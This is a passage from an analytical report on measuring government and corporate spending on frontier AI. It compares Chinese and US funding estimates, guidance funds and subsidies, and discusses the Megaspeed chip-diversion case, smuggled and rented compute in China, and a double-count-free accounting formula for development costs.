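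Their test also shows why city announcements make poor evidence. When Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for its AI industry, commentators compared it with annual American research budgets. But Tianjin is not the central government, the fund was neither annual nor focused on research, and the city had not spent the money.

The studies disagree most about the National Key R&D Programs, where Colvin and colleagues found an AI share of 0.7% and Acharya and Arnold found 3% to 13%. Colvin and colleagues used the American government's rule, which excludes projects that belong mainly to one of ten neighbouring fields, such as robotics. Applying 0.7% to all 371.8 billion yuan of applied research and development would give about $380 million, compared with Acharya and Arnold's estimate of $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion. Colvin and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation because both studies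 chose programmes already known to fund AI, but the calculation does show how much the estimate depends on the definition of AI.

By the same rule, the US budget for 2020 contained $654.4 million for civil AI research, plus $319.1 million for AI work within the neighbouring fields. This does not prove that the US government outspent China's, because the $138 million figure for China is a minimum based on three funding channels. The grants also cover different expenses, since American grants can pay up to two months of a senior researcher's salary, which Chinese grants cannot cover at all.

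Neither study measured frontier development. Both predate ChatGPT, and the AI grants that Acharya and Arnold found at the science foundation averaged about $93,000 each.

### What the 2026 budget contains

China has four official budgets. ChinaPower (2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists the following plans for 2025.

| Budget | Planned spending, 2025 | Main income | Main use |
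|---|---|---|---|
| General public budget | 29.7 trillion yuan | Taxes | Ordinary government, including science |
| Government funds budget | 12.49 trillion yuan | Land sales and special bonds | Infrastructure |
| State capital operations budget | 0.28 trillion yuan | State-owned firms | State-owned firms |
| Social insurance fund budget | 11.3 trillion yuan | Insurance funds | Pensions and medical insurance |

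The National People's Congress approved the 2026 plans on 12 March (Xinhua, *Report on China's central and local budgets*, 2026). MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, finds that the central government plans to spend 10% more on science and technology. This is a clear change of pace, since science spending by all levels of government rose only 27% in the six years to 2025. Yan's *Fiscal policy 2026* (2026) gives an increase of 7.2%, possibly because the figure covers a different level of government.

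AI spending is hard to find in this budget because AI is not a spending category. Local governments pay for much of China's science, but the finance ministry publishes no combined central and local spending targets by category. Some support for technology companies could appear under resource extraction and industry, where spending rose 78% between 2019 and 2024. The ministry had not yet published the 2025 figure when MERICS wrote.

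Much of the government's borrowing is also outside the main budget. The official deficit for 2026 is 4% of GDP, but Yan calculates a "broad" deficit of 9.2% by including special bonds and stabilisation funds. ChinaPower's similar calculation for 2025 gave 9.6%. Yan calls these bonds and funds "off-budget channels", but the largest are public. The government funds budget includes 4.4 trillion yuan of special-purpose bonds and 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long treasury bonds. These bonds mainly fund infrastructure, and the totals don't show how much goes to data centres.

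The published budget allows a rough update of the 2018 estimate. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts planned science and technology spending for 2025 at 1.24 trillion yuan, or about $171 billion. In 2018 civil R&D made up 52% of such spending. If that proportion held and 3% to 10% of civil R&D still went to AI, China's budgets would have funded roughly $3 billion to $9 billion of civil AI research in 2025. The AI share has probably risen since ChatGPT's release, but even doubling the top of the range gives about $18 billion. Any much larger figure for Chinese public spending on AI must therefore include something other than research grants.

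### Guidance funds and their announced size

China often channels government money through guidance funds. A ministry or city typically pledges a small part of a fund's capital and seeks the rest from state firms and private investors. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that 2,178 funds had a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) at the end of 2024. This figure, from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO, measures registered capital, which investors have promised but not necessarily paid in. It also includes vehicles that build infrastructure with private partners. Without those, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of the 10.39 trillion yuan they aimed to raise.

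Acharya and Arnold estimated how much of such a total might reach AI in one year. They started with 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other strategic technology.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Combined targets of the 48 funds | $628 billion |
| Raised by late 2018, if they had raised a third like guidance funds in general | $209 billion |
| Invested in 2018, if they invested a fifth of their capital | About $40 billion |
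| Invested in AI businesses | $2 billion to $8 billion |

Even the highest result is little more than 1% of the announced amount, and Acharya and Arnold consider it generous. They took the rate of one fifth a year from the state's chip fund, which invested unusually fast. They expect that only a fraction of the money went to research, since a company that sells shares to a fund can spend the proceeds on anything.

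Their last step could be too low. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, and a quarter of $40 billion would be $10 billion. But "AI-related" is a loose label. One of Wang's main examples of state-backed AI is Unitree, a humanoid robot maker that raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state and private investors after the industry ministry published guidelines for such robots.

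The same adjustments apply to the newer funds. In 2025 the planning agency and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital fund with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Officials say it should draw in about a trillion yuan over its lifetime, a headline figure of $140 billion, mostly from regional governments and private investors. If the fund invests its own 100 billion yuan evenly over ten years, the usual maximum according to Acharya and Arnold, and a quarter goes to AI-related firms, those firms would receive about $350 million a year.

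Adding up every layer of funds can also count the same capital up to three times. The same national fund seeded three regional funds of 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, and these finance smaller funds that private investors usually run. The National AI Industry Investment Fund's 60 billion yuan came partly from the chip fund's third phase of 344 billion yuan, so those two totals also overlap.

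Both funds are also meant for much more than frontier models. The chip fund has raised about 687 billion yuan in three phases for chip factories and their suppliers. AI developers may later buy the chips, but the factories are not part of their research. The AI fund covers areas ranging from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars.

Companies do not keep all of this money. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let the investor demand a refund with interest if the company misses a target, such as listing its shares by a set date. About two thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable. Such an investment is closer to a loan than to a research grant, and a state fund that gets its money back has contributed much less than it invested.

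### State-owned firms, bank loans and cheap power

A state-owned company's AI spending appears in its own accounts but generally not in any of the four budgets. The state capital operations budget records what the state receives from its firms and puts into them, but not what the firms spend. Renmin University researchers cited by China Banking News expected a group of companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and China's three big state-owned telecoms operators, to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025, up 58% from the previous year.

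Researchers have no easy way to decide how much of a state firm's investment counts as government money. Colvin and colleagues considered counting a portion of it but gave up, because they would have had to justify a percentage for each firm and probably for each purchase. They treated state-owned firms as businesses, while recognising that some of the firms' spending serves the government's aims. That is a sensible default for a total that already includes companies, though it makes the state's role look smaller than it is.

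At the end of 2024, small and medium-sized technology firms in China owed banks 3.27 trillion yuan, about 570 billion yuan (21.2%) more than a year earlier. The state dominates the banking system and had told banks to favour technology. The total includes loans built up over years by technology firms of every kind, and the firms have to repay them. The public contribution is the interest the firms avoid. If a state bank charged 2% on a loan of 1 billion yuan when a commercial lender would have charged 4% (both rates are invented), the subsidy would be 20 million yuan a year.

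**Power.** Cheap electricity saves a frontier developer little. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier costs $8.5 billion a year, of which only $0.9 billion is operating costs, including electricity. Halving the price of electricity would therefore lower the total by at most about 5%. Power can still matter a great deal where supply is short, but that is a separate issue from subsidy.

**Computing.** Subsidies for chips or rented machines can save developers much more, since hardware is most of the cost. They can also make a developer's accounts understate the computing it used. If a city paid 40% of a developer's 100-million-yuan bill for rented chips, the developer might record an expense of only 60 million yuan.

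Governments also build AI supercomputers directly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Epoch AI data to count public and public-private systems. It lists 85 in China by 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. These counts are cumulative since 2010 and ignore size, so an old university machine counts as much as a new one many times larger.

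Public money also pays for capacity that goes unused. China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan was supposed to move heavy computing to western provinces with cheaper power. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Wang reports that many centres have since run at 20% to 30% of capacity or stood idle, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

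### Why the published totals for China disagree

The later totals for China measure different things from the 2018 studies and from one another. Stanford HAI estimates that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from another Stanford centre, SCCEI, that summarises *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), puts such funds' investments in all sectors at $912 billion over "the past decade". In the most quoted recent forecast, Bank of America expected $84 billion to $98 billion of AI spending in China in 2025, including $56 billion of public investment, according to VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* (2026).

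| Estimate by | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold | $2.0–8.4 billion | 2018 | Public AI research, civil and military |
| Colvin and colleagues | At least $0.138 billion | 2018 | Central civil AI research in three channels |
| Stanford HAI | $184 billion | 2000–2023 | Guidance funds' investments in AI firms |
| SCCEI | $912 billion | "The past decade" | Government venture funds' investments in all sectors |
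| Bank of America, in VoxUkraine | $56 billion | 2025 (forecast) | Public part of spending on "AI development programs" |

Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is $7.7 billion a year, close to the top of Acharya and Arnold's range for guidance funds in 2018. But Beijing only began to promote these funds heavily around 2014. If the funds invested nearly all the money in the last ten years of the period, the average for those years would be about $18 billion a year. The $184 billion is about a fifth of the $912 billion, roughly in line with Wang's "nearly a quarter", though the two amounts may cover different years.

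The state's influence may well extend beyond these sums. SCCEI reports that 71% of the AI firms with both government and private venture funding got the government money first, and that private investors treated it as a signal. If a state fund invests 100 million yuan and private investors then add 300 million, an analyst could reasonably say that the state money brought in the private money, but should not count all 400 million yuan as public spending.

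The Bank of America forecast is hard to use. Its $56 billion for government spending is about seven times the highest estimate of public AI research in 2018. That difference does not measure growth, because $56 billion is almost a third of China's whole science and technology budget for 2025 and so must include a good deal of spending on data centres, state firms or investment funds. The forecast also leaves only $28 billion to $42 billion for everyone else, while the Renmin researchers expected about $68 billion from a handful of large companies. Counting the state telecoms operators as public would explain some of this gap, but VoxUkraine reports the forecast without the bank's definitions, so the two figures cannot be reconciled.

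None of the five totals isolates frontier development. Developers' own accounts are still the closest thing to a direct measure, and the sums in them are comparatively small. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $357 million on R&D compute over roughly a year, less than 1% of $56 billion. Larger Chinese developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance surely spend far more, but mostly from their own revenue.

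### American grants and defence contracts

The American government publishes individual awards, so researchers can count AI spending award by award. Stanford HAI searched federal records of grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside the normal purchasing rules. It counted money only from when AI first appeared in an award, so that it would not include the full value of an old contract with a new AI component. The total was about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

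| Type of award | 2024 | 2013–2024 | Median award | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $5.05 billion | $15.9 billion | $304,000 | Health department and National Science Foundation |
| Contracts | $0.69 billion | $3.9 billion | $150,000 | Defence Department |
| Other transaction agreements | $0.12 billion | $0.65 billion | $1.0 million | Defence Department |

These are legal obligations to pay, so they are firmer than a fund's target. Stanford HAI's European total of $3.7 billion for the same years is less reliable because many European contracts state only a maximum value. The American grants are also fairly close to the official budget. They came to about $0.7 billion in 2020, when the government planned a little under $1 billion for civil AI research.

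Very little of this money can be going to frontier development. The health department and the science foundation each provided around 40% of the grant money in 2024. About 72 median-sized grants would be needed to fund the earlier example of a $22 million training run of 10^25 FLOP, and universities spread such grants over thousands of unrelated projects. All federal awards in 2024 totaled $5.9 billion, about what Anthropic alone spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

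Stanford HAI compares its total of $20.4 billion in public awards over twelve years with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 alone, which understates the annual gap. But private investment funds many kinds of companies and purposes, and only part of it pays for research.

Contracts require more careful interpretation than grants because many of them buy a product. An agency that pays for chatbot access is an ordinary customer. The largest contractor in Stanford HAI's data is ECS, a Virginia technology services company that does not develop frontier models.

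### Classified spending

The Defence Department accounts for about three quarters of American contracts and other transaction agreements for AI, or about $600 million in 2024. The amounts appear much larger in budget documents. Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government analysis that found $4 billion for AI and machine-learning research in the department's plans for 2020. Stanford HAI's method gives only about $550 million in contracts and other transaction agreements across all agencies that year.

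Much of the difference has explanations other than secret spending. Planned spending does not always lead to a contract, a drone programme may use AI without mentioning it in the contract description, and the department's own laboratories do some of the work. Classified contracts, which the public procurement database leaves out, may account for some of the remainder, but their share can't be calculated from these two numbers.

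Acharya and Arnold's method for China works slightly better because it starts from a published total. The 308.8 billion yuan not assigned to any line is an upper limit on any military research included in that total. A similar calculation for the United States would need a published total that includes classified programmes and separates research from other spending. Even that calculation would not show AI's share. The South China Morning Post, reporting on a separate study of Chinese military contracts, also notes that secrecy makes both countries' military AI budgets hard to calculate.

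Even with a secret budget, a programme to train frontier models would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. If an agency bought them from Nvidia, the sales would be included in Nvidia's reported revenue. A programme that only adapted existing models would need much less hardware and would be far easier to hide. Its budget could still be large, since salaries, sensors and aircraft can cost more than computing.

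### Tax relief, equity stakes and guarantees

American support also takes forms that no count of grants and contracts includes. Tax relief is probably the easiest to overlook, because the government collects less money instead of spending more. A typical one-gigawatt data centre contains $26 billion of servers and networking. If a state exempted that equipment from a 5% sales tax (a hypothetical rate), the owner would save $1.3 billion, more than twice what the Defence Department awarded in AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024.

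The exemption would change who bore the cost of the chips but would not directly increase their number. An analyst measuring resources should record the $26 billion of equipment, while one measuring public support should record the $1.3 billion of lost tax. The same distinction applies to cheap land. A January 2025 executive order set out plans to lease federal sites to companies building frontier data centres. This help is aimed specifically at frontier development, but it would not count as AI spending in Stanford HAI's data.

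The American counterpart to China's chip fund is the CHIPS and Science Act, which appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors. The fund's third phase is nearly as large, at $47.5 billion. Wang warns against comparing the two directly, since the American law offers a fixed package of grants and tax credits, while the Chinese fund buys shares and is one of many overlapping subsidies. The Chinese state may get its money back by selling the shares. Neither sum belongs in a total for frontier AI development, because both pay for factories that also make chips for phones and cars.

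Government equity stakes do not always give a developer more money. If the US government bought $5 billion of new shares from an AI developer, the developer would have $5 billion more to spend. If it bought existing shares from other investors, the developer would get nothing. If it took shares in return for $5 billion of grants it had already promised, public support would not increase, though a careless list might count the same $5 billion twice, once as grants and once as investment.

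A government can also guarantee a developer's debts. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, caused controversy by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing, according to The Asset, a financial magazine. Such a guarantee could lower OpenAI's interest costs and let it borrow much more. Like Nvidia's guarantees, it would be a measure of risk rather than spending.

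### Gulf investors

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, and in the Gulf its capital comes mainly from oil and gas. When such a fund buys shares or part of a data centre, the state exchanges one asset for another, so the purchase usually does not appear as spending in the government's budget. Most details about these purchases come from the companies that receive the money.

State money from the Gulf can also reach AI developers through state-controlled companies. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm backed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in a $400 million deal. Aramco is a state-controlled oil company, so a list of sovereign wealth fund deals would omit this one. The $400 million is the size of the whole deal, and Aramco's share may have been smaller.

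This investment is closer to frontier development than almost anything in China's guidance-fund totals, because Z.ai trains large general-purpose models. It is nearly twice the $216 million that Z.ai later spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. But the company could also use the money for salaries or for serving customers, and an analyst who added the investment to Z.ai's research spending would count some of the money twice, because the investment helped fund that research.

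Data centres are a less direct contribution. Stanford HAI lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries where OpenAI's Stargate project has partnerships, but it counts only three state-backed AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa by 2025. The count excludes planned machines because plans change.

If a Gulf fund paid 40% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre for an American developer to rent, and other investors paid the rest, the fund would put in about $15 billion during construction, based on Epoch AI's figures. That is roughly three quarters of the total Stanford HAI found in American federal awards over twelve years. The share of the fund's money that supported frontier development would depend on the tenant. The rent would repay the fund over time, so the Gulf state would supply the capital while the developer bore the cost.

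## Computing power whose owner or user is unclear

Outsiders can identify neither the owner nor the user of a significant minority of the world's AI chips, even though the chip makers have recorded the sales. Most research on these chips concerns China. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips there since October 2022, so some Chinese companies rent machines in other countries, which is generally legal, and some buy smuggled chips.

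Sales records can fail to identify a chip's user even when nobody has broken the law. Suppose an American server maker buys Nvidia chips and sells the finished servers to a company in Singapore, which installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in China. Nvidia's accounts can correctly show an American customer and the server maker's a Singaporean one, but no company's accounts cover the whole chain. A reseller adds another link, and a holding company can obscure who controls any company in the chain. If someone later moves the servers to a country where export rules forbid them, the earlier sales records don't change.

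### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became a very large buyer of Nvidia chips within about two years. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a news investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers with only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The case is largely about this difference of roughly 50,000 GPUs.

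American authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads the criminal inquiry. Neither has disclosed any charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after investigators asked for its sales records. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that is an administrative restriction rather than a court's finding. Companies on the list need a licence for American exports and will probably be refused one.

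One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports Alibaba's reply that the listing is "erroneous" and that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that Megaspeed hasn't disclosed how many it owns.

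Since February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service have been investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, broke Singaporean law by making false declarations about servers they exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Investigators want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else.

The home affairs ministry published findings on 12 November 2026, but only about Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences related to the declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They gave her a stern warning because they assessed that she had provided inaccurate information to downplay her role in the company. Berita Harian's *MHA* attributes the shortage of evidence to the limited information Singapore received from the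 United States and other jurisdictions.

These findings don't clear Megaspeed. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that, a day after the American blacklisting, Singapore's prime minister confirmed that the police investigation of the company and six people remains open. Malaysia's trade ministry is also examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its hardware, though the country's prime minister has said there is no evidence that it did. On the public evidence, the 50,000 GPUs could be in China, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, or the two counts might not be fully comparable.

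Singapore has brought charges in a separate case. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes fraud-related charges against the Aperia group and others. Prosecutors have since charged a buyer of 917 of Aperia's servers. The charges are still allegations, and they don't involve Megaspeed.

### Nvidia's sales by country

The Megaspeed case also drew attention to how Nvidia reports its sales. Nvidia used to break down its revenue by customers' billing addresses, but in 2025 it switched to the countries of their headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown. Revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion by then, according to a Financial Times report cited in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). The New York Times says that Nvidia made the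 change after the newspaper's October 2025 report on Megaspeed, but the timing alone doesn't show why Nvidia made it.

The SEC is examining Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges. Khaleej Times' *US investigates Nvidia accounting practices amid deepening turmoil* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the inquiry is connected to the change in geographical reporting. House Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed.

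Neither a customer's billing address nor its headquarters shows where chips are or who uses them. If an American cloud company orders through a Singapore office, its purchase counts as Singaporean by billing address and American by headquarters. Headquarters are the better guide to which country's companies own the chips. Billing addresses show how much business passes through a trading hub, but the $104 billion does not measure chips installed in Singapore. Nvidia could publish both breakdowns, and investigators could use the differences to decide where to look.

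### What each tracing method can prove

Analysts can use customs records to compare one country's exports with another's imports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two customs services may value goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. Each country's records also end at its border. In 2025, Singapore's law minister said the last known destination of the servers in the Aperia case was Malaysia and added, "We have no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

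Company registers name shareholders and directors, but an investigator needs the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Megaspeed's sole shareholder is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and Financial Express reports that the research group C4ADS could not identify Swiftdata's beneficial owner. Beneficial ownership rules require companies to identify this person, but the information is usually self-reported, and in some countries only the authorities can see it.

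Register entries can also be a poor guide to what exists or who is in charge. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, visited the address of a company owned by Megaspeed's Singaporean director and found a co-working space that had no record of the company. Media reports say Huang's term as managing director ended in November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Loan filings can reveal links that a shareholder list doesn't, such as Apex's claim on Speedmatrix's assets. But even a complete register would identify only the owners of the machines, not the customers who rent them.

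Cloud customer checks could fill that gap. Banks already have to verify who their customers are, and in January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a similar rule for cloud companies. A check can establish who signed a contract and which company controls the signatory, but it can't easily show what the customer runs or whether the customer lets someone else use the computing power. Cloud companies volunteer very little of this information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four major American providers would say, when asked, what share of their compute served companies based in China.

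An inspector who visits a data centre can count the machines and read their serial numbers. This is strong evidence of what was there that day, but the machines may move later, and a customer in another country may be using them over the internet. If there are fewer machines than expected, the count doesn't show where the missing ones went.

Chip location checks would run continuously. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that would rule out China but not Singapore. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary networks add delays. The method also depends on the key staying secret, and it can't identify who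 has rented the chip.

### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that left the legitimate supply chain and one based on China's resale market.

The supply-chain calculation starts with allegations in indictments and news reports, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers and claim that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, although Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*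 reports that the wider American enforcement effort has led to charges against 17 defendants in six investigations.

Epoch AI discounts the allegations because some may be false, then scales the result up to include undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, and investigators and journalists detect 25% of all smuggling (Epoch's median assumption), the total would be 600,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, and less than 190,000 at 80%. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a reasonable starting point but weak evidence about chip smuggling. Epoch's own median estimate using this method is 530,000.

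For the resale market, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch's combined interval is narrower than either separate interval because Epoch averages the two sets of results. Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors in the two sets are independent. The two calculations share some cases and news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

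Two earlier estimates are lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, using evidence that included 132 online listings for restricted chips. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch used part of the CNAS method. A single case can also change the estimates substantially, as when news of the Supermicro allegations raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

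### Chinese developers' rentals abroad

Chinese companies may get more computing power from rented machines abroad than from smuggled chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest large language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It also reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 38,000 H100s. As of May 2026, American law generally permitted such rentals.

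ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The most important project is a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, and this multiplier is the same kind of guess as Epoch's detection rate.

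King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets upper and lower limits on the amount rented. She starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and removes sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Epoch's unnamed "Other" owners lowers the upper limit to about 9 million. Chinese companies could have reached that limit only by renting every available chip. King's lower limit of 670,000 comes from reported rentals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

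Distance seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using these machines for large training runs. During training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly already train models in data centres outside China. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because signals take time to travel to and from China. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than this delay.

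The supply of machines to rent may now grow more slowly. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The requirement does not apply to American companies and their subsidiaries, or to machines already installed in those countries.

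### How much this adds to China's computing power

ChinaTalk's estimates put smuggled and rented chips beside the better-documented parts of China's supply.

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
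| All | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's legally imported and domestically made chips equal an estimated 7% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Including smuggled and rented chips raises the estimate to about 14%, so about half of China's estimated capacity depends on the weakest evidence. Under Epoch AI's higher estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power inside China, roughly as much as xAI had at the end of 2025.

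A companion article from ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the article's author called his method less precise and acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

### Entering uncertain capacity in a total

When it is unclear who owns or uses computing power, a total for frontier AI development should include it only as a range, with a stated probability that the chips are used for that purpose. A single figure would combine uncertainty about whether the chips reached their supposed destination with uncertainty about how they are used.

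Between zero and 111,000 H100-equivalents of Megaspeed's missing GPUs may be in China. Any buyers there may not be frontier developers. One $120 million order among Epoch's cases was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. If nothing else is known about a chip, world figures suggest a roughly 20% chance that it is used for frontier R&D, because the five large American developers had around 40% of operating AI compute and OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D. Entering 20% of 111,000, or about 22,000, would be misleading because a single developer might have all the chips or none.

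The probability should reflect evidence of how the computing power is used. Rented computing power should get a higher probability than diverted chips because Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on it. The probabilities below are illustrative assumptions.

| Entry | Capacity, H100-equivalents | Probability that a chip serves frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips (Epoch AI) | 290,000–1.6 million | 10–30% |
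| Rentals abroad (ChinaTalk) | 600,000–1.8 million | 25–50% |

Multiplying the low estimates of capacity and probability, and then the high estimates, gives an expected contribution of 29,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents for diverted chips and 150,000 to 900,000 for rentals. An analyst should publish these inputs with the results so that readers can substitute their own assumptions.

Megaspeed's missing GPUs don't need a separate line, because Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips already allows for them. If the company's inventory shows that they are in Malaysia and its contracts show that Chinese developers rent them, they should move from the first row to the second. The world total would stay the same, since Nvidia's sales already include the chips.

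## Adding the parts without counting anything twice

A single rack of chips can appear in a chip maker's sales, a cloud company's assets, a developer's rent and a lender's loan book. To count it once, an analyst needs a rule for choosing among these records. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring R&D, strongly recommends collecting figures from the organisation that performs the research instead of the one that pays for it, because the performer knows whether the money went to research and in which year. If a ministry gives a company $100 million for research and the company passes $30 million of it to a university, the company reports $70 million and the university reports $30 million.

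### The account for one year

No single source gives a formula for frontier AI. The one below is a synthesis of the OECD's rules and the cost categories used by Epoch AI:

development cost = s × (rent + depreciation + power) + staff + data + support

Here, s is the share of the developer's compute used for development. Rent covers the machines it hires, while depreciation and power cover the machines it owns, with other running costs included in power. Staff is researchers' pay, including share awards, which the OECD also counts as a labour cost. Data covers only purchased data, because the compute terms already include synthetic data. Support is the value of subsidies and free services not counted in the other terms.

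The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Cost in the year | Share counted | Development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | $6.0 billion | 60% | $3.6 billion |
| Depreciation and power, own machines | $2.0 billion | 60% | $1.2 billion |
| Research staff | $1.5 billion | All | $1.5 billion |
| Outside data | $0.3 billion | All | $0.3 billion |
| Free compute used for research | $0.2 billion | All | $0.2 billion |
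| Total | | | $6.8 billion |

The account leaves out money from investors and cash grants because it records what the developer spends that money on. A developer's purchase of shares in a supplier doesn't count either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records that Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, for a 49% stake. Only what Meta then pays Scale for data belongs in the data term.

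An industry total must also avoid double-counting payments between developers. When Anthropic rents machines from xAI, Anthropic's account includes the rent, so xAI's account must exclude the depreciation and power costs of those machines.

Public figures give only part of Anthropic's total for 2025. Its audited compute bill was $7.33 billion. Research and internal use made up at least 51% of compute spending in the first half of the year, by the subtraction method described earlier, and Epoch AI's estimate from press reports implies 60% for the whole year. Those shares put development compute at $3.8 billion to $4.4 billion. All other operating costs came to $5.3 billion, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that paid for research staff and data. The total is therefore between $3.8 billion and $9.7 billion, not counting any free services.

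### Thirty billion dollars of headlines

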